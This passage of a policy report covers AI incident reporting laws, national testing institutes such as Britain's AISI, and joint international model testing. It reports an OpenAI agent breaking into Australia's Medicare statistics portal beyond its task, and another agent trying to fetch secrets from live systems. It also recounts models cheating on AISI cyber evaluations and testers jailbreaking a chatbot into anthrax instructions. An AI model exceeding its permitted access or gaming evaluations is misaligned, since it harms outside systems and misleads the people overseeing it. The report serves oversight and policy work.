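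In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that incident reporting was "still only under consideration". She also objected that it might apply only to the operators of essential services that are victims of incidents, and not to AI companies.

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)). According to Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion piece from a firm that sells AI security, the new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes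 an incident. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. If the minister cannot describe a reportable incident, companies will struggle to recognise one, which makes the secondary legislation important.

### The Medicare breach under each design

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. All times are Australian.

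Early on 19 June (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

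OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. But Australia has only non-binding guidance on incident reporting by AI providers, so OpenAI missed no deadline under an AI law.

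OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and then at least 29 more to tell anybody in Australia. Services Australia opened the email at 2.12pm on 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The table applies each design to those dates, assuming that the country concerned was the victim and that the breach met the trigger.

| Design | Who reports, and to whom | When the clock starts | When the report is due |
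|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | OpenAI, to the AI Office | By 12 August, if awareness starts it | "Without undue delay"; the actual gap was at least 29 days |
| India's CERT-In guidelines | The organisation attacked, to CERT-In | 11 September, 2.12pm, if reading the email counts | 8.12pm the same day |
| India's proposed database | Anyone willing to report | No clock | No deadline |
| UK Bill, general cyber duty | The operator, to its regulator and the NCSC | 11 September, 2.12pm, or 15 September, if only a confirmed incident counts | First notice within 24 hours, report within 72 |

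Only the EU design puts the duty to report on the company that knew first. Under the British and Indian rules, the reporting period could not have begun until OpenAI chose to write, because Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion itself. A duty on victims is of little use when they do not know they have been attacked, so Polo's objection about victims is a serious one.

Whether an organisation meets the deadlines in the British design also depends on when it is considered to have become aware of the problem. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26pm on 15 September. Services Australia would have missed both British deadlines if awareness began when its staff opened the email, even though it notified the Directorate within a day of confirming the vulnerability.

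The incident may well not have met the trigger. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and a company could reasonably say that a breach of a statistics portal with no loss of personal data was not "serious" or "significant". OpenAI might also have argued that the EU duty covers models on the market, not an internal agent. A government that wants such cases reported should make unauthorised access to an outside system a trigger, whatever the damage, and should cover models that a developer uses only internally.

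The OECD format would have improved the content of OpenAI's email but would not have made it arrive sooner. None of the designs would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident even gives the company a mild reason not to look too hard. The remedy is a second duty to monitor what agents do and review the logs within a set time. The EU design also does not specify who warns the victim, since a report to the AI Office does not by itself reach the agency whose server is exposed.

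### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because a safeguard worked or by luck. Miller gives an example from his own firm, HelmGuard, whose defences stopped an AI agent that tried to fetch secrets from live systems. Because the attempt failed, any report under the UK Bill would be voluntary, even though the next agent to try this may face weaker defences. Miller's company has an interest in more monitoring, but the example is fair.

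Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the twenty jurisdictions, and only two texts that deal with harm that has not yet happened. The EU's Code of Practice defines a near miss, but a provider has to act on one only if it judges that there are reasonable grounds to think the event materially undermines its case for the model's safety. Even then, the AI Office would learn of the event soonest through an update to the provider's safety documents. Korea's financial guidelines are simpler and call for a report whenever there is concern that a systemic incident may occur, but they are voluntary and cover only the financial sector.

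The weakness of the European approach is that the developer who sees a problem also decides whether anyone else learns of it. But requiring developers to report every odd action by an agent would be unworkable for a company that runs billions of tests, and no regulator could read all the reports. It seems feasible to require reports only when an agent tries to reach systems outside the test, obtain credentials or switch off monitoring. Developers could record other odd actions in a log that inspectors can ask to see.

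The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), drafted mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. It found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Why nobody combines the reports

Every reporting duty in the mapping requires an organisation to report on what it controls. A developer reports on its own model, a bank on its own systems and an online platform on its own service. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions whose job is to compare reports from different developers.

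The events of 2026 show how separate incident reports can miss a common factor. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. In several cases, the same Israeli company, Irregular, was testing the agents. That does not prove Irregular was at fault, but an investigator would want to check the connection early. An organisation that receives only one notice cannot see it, and neither can a regulator that receives reports from only one developer.

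This is partly because governments attached reporting to existing relationships between a supervisor and its firms, so the information stays inside each relationship. The definitions also differ, so two reports are hard to compare even when one office holds both. Work by Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found the same gap in California, even though the state hosts frontier developers. Its law has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

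Public databases fill the gap only partly. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but it relies on public accounts, so it could not have included the Medicare breach until somebody made it public. Financial regulation is a better model, because rules on operational resilience already require firms to add up their incidents and look for common causes. A government could ask its cyber agency to do the same with AI reports from every regulator, using the OECD criteria as a common form. A small country would receive too few reports to show patterns, which is one reason people have called for shared international reporting.

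### Building an emergency plan

An incident report is useful only if somebody can act on it. The UK government believes serious incidents involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than its existing emergency arrangements can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. Whittlestone argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that even a minister who doubts the more extreme risks of AI has reason to fear a wave of AI-assisted attacks on power or water, and that the same emergency preparation helps with both.

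The plan should begin by naming one office to take charge, whichever agency learns of an incident first. Australia had plenty of capable bodies in September 2026, but they learned of the breach one after another. Services Australia told the Signals Directorate five days after OpenAI's email. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard after nine days. On the ninth day a member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved the institute, and its security chief replied that it had not, because his team had been busy with verification and containment. Those were reasonable priorities for a cyber team, but a plan would have made someone else responsible for notifying the other bodies.

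Britain has begun to assign the work of preparing for AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the digital ministry are to develop ways of containing incidents that involve AI agents, while the security minister leads a separate programme on cyber attacks. These assignments do not settle who would be in charge during an incident.

The government also needs a named contact at each large developer who can be reached at any hour, and developers need a government address that someone monitors. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. The Signals Directorate later helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, but the call was set for five days later. A legal duty to appoint a local representative, like Korea's, would help, and a country without such a law can ask developers for names.

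The government and the AI company should also agree beforehand on who announces what. Information Age reports that Australian officials worried OpenAI would publish before the government was ready, and planned to ask the company to promise to say nothing without mutual agreement. Such a promise may suit a minister, but it could leave other agencies running similar software exposed in the meantime. A better agreement would limit any silence to a short period and allow confidential warnings from the start.

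The plan also has to cover cyber defence, since the immediate task in cases like Medicare is to fix the security flaw. Services Australia took the portal offline at 6pm on 15 September, more than five days after the email arrived. Switching off a hospital's records would do much more harm than switching off a statistics website, so the plan should list which services officials may disconnect, on whose authority and with what backup.

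British figures give some idea of what steady work on defence can achieve. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. ITPro reported that two pilot projects using frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. These figures come from the government itself and count repairs rather than prevented attacks.

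The UK Government promised £90 million in a press release to strengthen the cyber defences of small and medium-sized businesses. That is general security spending, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an AI incident desk, which would need far fewer people. Attacks can cost much more. Miller notes that after hackers shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for over a month, the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the carmaker and its suppliers going.

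Exercises test whether incident reporting and emergency plans work. The World Internet Conference lists emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises among the most evident gaps in the countries it assessed. The simplest exercise is a tabletop one, in which officials talk through an invented crisis, and it mainly takes up their time. The script could follow the Medicare timeline, starting with an email from a foreign developer that arrives at 2.42am. The organisers record when somebody reads it, who is told next, who has the authority to shut the system down and whether anyone calls the AI specialists. They then revise the plan and repeat the exercise with a hospital in place of a statistics portal.

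Finally, the plan should list the foreign agencies to warn and specify what officials may tell them, because a flaw that an agent has used in one country may exist in the same software elsewhere. According to Telecompaper, the British amendments would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Such limits protect sensitive details, but they exclude countries such as Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya, which would need their own agreements with developers or neighbours.

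OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unopened for almost 36 hours, and the weekend then slowed the checks. A common objection to incident reporting is that reports go unread without staff, but Services Australia was not short of people. Its security operations centre worked around the clock, while the mailbox was checked once a day. Sending developers' reports to the centre would have cost almost nothing.

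Once reports are frequent, staffing limits how well a government can judge which ones matter. Services Australia's team could confirm a software flaw, but a report that a model had deceived its testers would require different skills. A government with few specialists can start with a narrow trigger for reporting, send the reports to the cyber desk that already works at night, and keep one or two people on call who understand how the models behave. It should widen the trigger only when those people can keep up with the reports.

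## Funding a national testing body and safety research

Specialists who can judge an incident report can also look for dangerous behaviour before an incident happens. AI safety institutes such as Britain's AISI employ them to run evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Developers also run evaluations, and most official texts rely on them to do so. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow evaluation by an independent third party.

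Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that developers' safety research followed no common standard and that some tests need national-security knowledge only governments can use. For instance, to judge whether a chatbot's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps most amateurs fail at, and no government would want to give a company a list of those steps.

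### How the British institute works

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes AISI as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has no statutory mandate, so ministers could set it up without waiting for Parliament and can change it just as easily. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and shifted its focus to match. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to Parliament. Governments also reorganise ministries. A House of Commons committee's letter of September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, is addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a renamed business department. A statute would better protect a testing body from such changes, but the body would take longer to set up.

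DSIT allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* but did not specify the period. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain was spending roughly eight times as much even before the extra money.

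The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. The New York Times's figure of roughly 100 employees seems to leave out those teams. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year. If 100 technical staff earned the maximum, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's annual budget. Salaries for ten specialists on the same scale would cost at most £1.45 million a year, before pensions and payroll taxes. A smaller country can use that as a rough ceiling for a small team's salaries, though it would also have to pay for computing and for building the tests.

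Pay is the main obstacle to recruitment. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". The institute also hires from universities and the intelligence services. People who know the industry well often hold stakes in AI companies, so a testing body needs conflict-of-interest rules before it hires anyone. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined.

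The institute then needs access to models. Anyone can test a released model through an ordinary customer account, but the institute needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release. The agreement has to settle which version the testers receive, how long they have before release, who pays for the computing, and what they may publish. It should also specify whether the safeguards are on. Testers want a version that does not refuse requests when they are measuring what the model can do, but they need the version customers will use when they are measuring how well the safeguards work.

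Agreements also differ in how much they reveal about a model's development. The AI Security Institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Companies may describe their methods only in general terms. Either way, the institute mostly has to infer a model's dangers from its behaviour.

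The institute cannot test for everything, and in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* it gave priority to misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber attacks. It may also test a released model again after a major update, or when outsiders find a new way to draw out more of its capabilities. One of its methods is human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This matters because a dangerous answer adds little risk if anyone can find it in a library. Schwab and colleagues found the method in only two texts in the mapping, AISI's and the EU's Code of Practice.

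The New York Times watched four experts test a chatbot's safeguards. They asked it for the ingredients needed to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Testers share such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

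Interpreting the results also takes skill. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer before they trust the score. Testing has also caused incidents, so staff have to contain a model and monitor it while it works.

The institute publishes some of its findings and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is reasonable because a published method for defeating a safeguard could help criminals, but it prevents outsiders from checking much of the institute's work.

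### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, but a real attack on a company may involve dozens of steps across several computers.

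AISI therefore also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

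With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But they show that the model could complete the attack without a person guiding each step, which was the more important finding for anyone defending a network.

Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself. AISI also warned that its ranges were easier than many real targets. They had no active defenders or common defensive tools, and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended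 network.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

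British ministers acted on the findings two days after AISI published them. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) named Mythos in an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* and warned that AI models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. AISI gave organisations conventional advice: install security updates, control who has access, and keep logs. It could point them to Cyber Essentials, an existing government scheme that covers these basics.

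The evaluation also drew attention abroad. Security experts cited it widely, and The New York Times reported in May that the institute was becoming a blueprint for other governments. The Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that partly resembled the British approach. It is unclear how much of this interest came from the Mythos results, since AISI's chief technology officer had visited Australia to meet government leaders in 2025, well before the model existed.

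The Mythos evaluation gave governments new evidence, so it meets the criterion in the opening section, but it did not change what Anthropic had to do. The company had already decided to hold the model back.

### Costs and the shelf life of results

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a cyber range, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A tester who sets a lower limit may therefore conclude that a model cannot do a task when it only ran out of tokens.

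The AI Security Institute later found the same problem in tests of software engineering, mathematics and other fields. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the cost grows with the length of the task. Across 289 software and cyber tasks, an agent needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.

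AISI said in a briefing quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests* (2026) that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a million tokens cost $10, ten attempts on a cyber range at 100 million tokens each would cost $10,000, which most ministries could afford. At the same price, if a week-long task needed five billion tokens per attempt, ten attempts would cost $500,000 to test one model on that one task.

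Progress also makes tests obsolete. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. If a ministry signs a two-year contract for a fixed set of tests, models may pass all of them before the contract ends.

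A testing budget has to cover new tests every year and new equipment to run them. AISI expects to need cyber ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond, because undefended ranges will soon no longer distinguish between the best models.

### Institutes in other countries

Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions, and no two have quite the same role. The table compares seven of these bodies by how they come to test models. It also shows the main public work on testing in each jurisdiction, which in several cases comes from another agency.

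| Jurisdiction | Who tests, and on what terms | Main public work on testing |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI tests frontier models; developers take part by agreement | More than 30 models tested; a trends report; Inspect, free software for running tests |
| Canada | The government tests; developers take part by agreement | A 2026 strategy that promises to expand the institute |
| Japan | The government tests; developers take part by agreement | A 2026 purchasing guideline that requires tests before release and after major updates |
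| Singapore | Companies may use published methods; the government has said it will test frontier models itself | AI Verify, a testing framework; a 2026 starter kit for testing applications |
| India | Companies may use published methods | Governance guidelines; advice on AI-assisted hacking |
| Australia | The institute relies on voluntary cooperation; New South Wales requires its own agencies to assess the AI they use | The New South Wales AI Assessment Framework |
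| European Union | The AI Office can test a general-purpose model without the provider's consent | The Code of Practice; a promise to fund more capacity for testing by 2027 |

South Korea, France, Germany and Switzerland also have institutes, and none of the four can order a developer to do anything. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* lists institutes in Brazil, Israel and China as well, and warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops its own.

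A country that founds an institute today should not expect the access Britain has. Narayan, the AI minister, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Britain gained this access by starting early, spending heavily and hiring people whom developers respected. ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation* describes the Australian institute as a copy of the voluntary British model, but copying the organisation does not guarantee the same access. Developers gain less from a tenth tester than from the first, and each extra copy of an unreleased model adds a security risk.

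### Access that another government can interrupt

Even the British arrangement has proved fragile. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the new institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to allow this. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the government to name the developers that had refused.

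In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK's AISI new models until US authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the request, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

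By then, AISI had already been unable to test at least one model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month that it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company had made available only to a set of US organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

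Access resumed within weeks. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Infosecurity Magazine describes the episode as an American block on all testing bodies outside the United States, but British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to more than individual models. Narayan admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

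A law could make it harder for a company to refuse access, and would be most useful when the company is free to cooperate but prefers not to. The Commons business and science committee has called for statutory powers to examine models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Narayan has said the government would consider requiring tests before release if voluntary arrangements stopped working. But a British statute would not override an American export order, and a developer unable to comply with both could keep its model out of Britain.

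### Who can act on a finding

When AISI finds a serious flaw, it can tell the developer, brief ministers and publish its findings, but it cannot order the company to fix the flaw or delay the release. Eleven jurisdictions have evaluation bodies, and only the EU's, the AI Office, can act on what it finds. The section on domestic laws describes its powers.

Britain has skilled testers but no power to enforce. The EU gained strong legal powers while it was still building the staff and facilities to test models itself, and its AI Act allows providers to run the required adversarial tests without outside testers. Neither system yet combines independent testing with a duty to respond to the results.

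The Commons committee wants a separate regulator to fill the British gap. AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator could pause training, stop a release or suspend a service. Keeping the two bodies apart helps while access is voluntary, because a company may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish it. But it also causes delay, since the regulator must understand a finding before using it, and the regulator would need some specialists of its own.

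A country that cannot afford a regulator can still decide in advance how it will respond to a bad test result. Schwab and colleagues found that most texts name a kind of test without stating what counts as failure. A government could, for example, decide that its own agencies will stop using a model if testers can get it to reveal confidential records, a response that doesn't depend on what the developer does.

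### Cheaper ways to test

The simplest option is a small team inside an existing agency. Three or four people in a cyber agency or a digital ministry can test the AI systems the government uses, through ordinary customer accounts. They can start with questions from the New South Wales framework, such as whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. The team may find that an assistant leaks personal data or obeys instructions hidden in a document. But the team is unlikely to learn what the model could do without its safeguards, and it will see new models only after release. Canada may be moving this way, since its national research council recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models.

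A national testing body can test open-weight models without an agreement with their developers, because anyone can download the models' internal numbers and remove the safeguards. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Tests of open models therefore give a small country a slightly dated estimate of what the best closed models can do. These tests are also useful because criminals can run the same models without anyone monitoring their use.

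A government can also pay a university to do the work. Academics in Italy recently got an AI model to give bomb-related instructions by phrasing their requests as poetry, and they needed no access agreement to do it. University researchers can publish freely and train students who may later join the government. But they usually lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a biological or nuclear answer is dangerous, and their papers may appear after the model has been replaced. The contract should set short deadlines, name the official who will read the results, and require researchers to warn the developer before they publish a way around its safeguards.

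Some countries can run tests that the large institutes are poorly placed to run. A Kenyan team could check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili. Suppose the team writes 300 such requests in both languages, and the model refuses 285 in English but only 240 in Swahili. The developer then has at least 45 specific failures to fix, and the government has evidence that the company's published safety results do not hold for its citizens. Local speakers have to write the requests and judge the answers, because a machine translation may miss slang or regional references. The test measures only how the model responds to the listed requests, so it will not detect an ability to hack networks.

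Testing for one sector has a similar advantage. A country with a strong health service could use its doctors to check medical advice, and a financial supervisor could test how a bank's assistant responds to signs of fraud. These tests may also be cheaper to run than cyber tests. The Decoder reports that every model AISI tried on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, stopped improving within the standard token budget. More computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, which isn't possible for most questions to a doctor. The main expense of medical tests is the doctors' time.

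A specialism also gives a small team something to offer larger institutes in joint model tests. Specialising is a better use of four people than copying AISI's cyber work on a smaller scale. The copy would cost more, and a government would probably learn less from it than from AISI's published results.

### Research grants, fellowships and expert reports

A government can also spend part of the same budget on safety research. AISI has more than £15 million for grants. Its Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects, and a country with £1 million could fund five at the maximum amount. Most research on how to test models or detect deception can use open-weight models, so a grant programme depends much less on developers' goodwill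 than a testing programme does.

Spending figures do not show whether the research made any model safer. AISI's clearest research result is probably Inspect, software it built for its own evaluations and then released for free. DSIT calls it an international reference point for evaluations. That is the ministry's own assessment, but the tool does save small teams, including those in other governments, months of programming.

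Governments should be careful about accepting help from the companies whose models they test. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is due to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from AISI, and the credits may well speed up useful research. But at full value they exceed three years of AISI's planned core budget, and they come from two of the companies whose models AISI tests. A smaller government that receives such an offer should keep the credits away from its testers and publish the terms.

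Fellowships address the shortage of trained people. GovAI, a research organisation that runs fellowships and courses in AI policy, reported that people from its programmes went on to AISI, the US Senate and Google DeepMind in 2025. A small country that pays for such training may therefore lose its graduates to companies or richer governments. It can reduce this risk by guaranteeing fellows a job at home and asking them to stay for a year or two, though AI developers can still offer far more money.

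The cheapest contribution is probably an expert's time on the International AI Safety Report, a review of existing research on advanced AI chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and coordinated by the AI Security Institute. The report covers progress in AI, its risks, and the points on which researchers disagree. Participating governments can nominate an expert to advise on drafts. Because the report reviews existing research, a ministry cannot learn from it how a new model behaves, but the expert gets to know the evidence and the people who produced it. The report has also reached ministers. Kyle cited the 2025 edition when he told Parliament that dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

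Singapore has gone further and organised its own report. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out ten principles, including that people should be able to interrupt an AI system and that developers should validate it before deployment. The steering committee included researchers from American, Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean institutions, along with the head of an industry body for frontier developers. To bring them together, Singapore needed some funding, a few respected scientists of its own, and good enough relations with both the United States and China for people from each side to take part, but it did not need access to an unreleased model.

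## Joint testing and shared institutes

A government with only a few testers can get more out of them by working with institutes abroad. When two teams run the same test on the same model and get different scores, one of them has made a mistake or an undocumented choice that a team working alone would probably never notice. The quickest way to find it is to compare how each team ran the test.

Partners can also divide the work, so that one institute tests a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry while another tests how it behaves in Swahili. Junior staff learn from colleagues who have run many tests. An institute that finds a serious flaw could in principle warn the others before the model reaches their banks and hospitals. Shared methods would also spare companies from different tests in each country, which would be inefficient and often too expensive, according to *The AI Safety Institute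 International Network* (2024), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Joint work takes up staff time and makes institutes depend on each other. *Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, favours letting each institute specialise but warns that a diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation. A small team should therefore keep the ability to run its most important tests itself.

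### The Network and its members

The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed its founding statement, but CSIS reports that the US government announced in September that Kenya would be the final member for now. The Network's members first met in San Francisco that November. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the meeting also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

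The group still has its ten original members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, they removed "Safety" from the group's name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government said the new focus on measurement reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The Network does not appear to have published a procedure for joining. *Safer together* urged the members to set clear criteria at their first meeting, and Kenya's entry suggests that admission is largely a diplomatic decision. A country that wants to join should probably approach Britain first and have something specific to offer, such as speakers of a language that no member covers.

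In February 2026 the Network's members published a list of testing practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they met in Seoul in July, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document. The Network (NAAIMES) wrote this guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), for third-party evaluators. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers.

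Under the guidance, testers should first write down what they want to measure and why. They should then choose a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that is hard enough to separate the best models, with answers those models are unlikely to have seen in training. They should mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts to find out the best each model can do, since a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability. They should also compare a sample of the automated marks with human ones.

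NAAIMES leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. That excludes most of the British tests described in the previous section, including the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed. A new team can learn good habits from the document, but not how to tell whether a model is dangerous. The members plan to cover agents next.

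The French institute also published advice for evaluators short of money and staff. It recommends that they first ask which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests and run more thorough ones only if those find something. This advice may be more useful than the main document for a ministry with three testers.

### The three joint tests

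The Network has published three joint tests, all between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later ones. Members ran the tests mainly to improve their methods.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
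| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models acting as agents, one closed and one open-weight |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Main material | School maths, reading comprehension, general questions | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks |
| Separate cyber tests | No | Yes, led by the UK | Yes, led by the UK |

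The teams wanted to test themselves, so the first exercise used public benchmarks that were probably too easy to distinguish between the best models. On the maths problems, Singapore measured 89.9 percent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4, although all three had given the model eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on how long the model could reason. After they matched these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. If Singapore had tested alone, it might have understated the model's ability at maths.

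The gap on the reading test came from deliberate choices about how to prompt the model. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team had spent time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two gave it basic instructions. With a legal pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. A government that writes a test score into a rule or contract therefore has to specify the prompts and settings as well.

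The American team also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and designed the second exercise around them.

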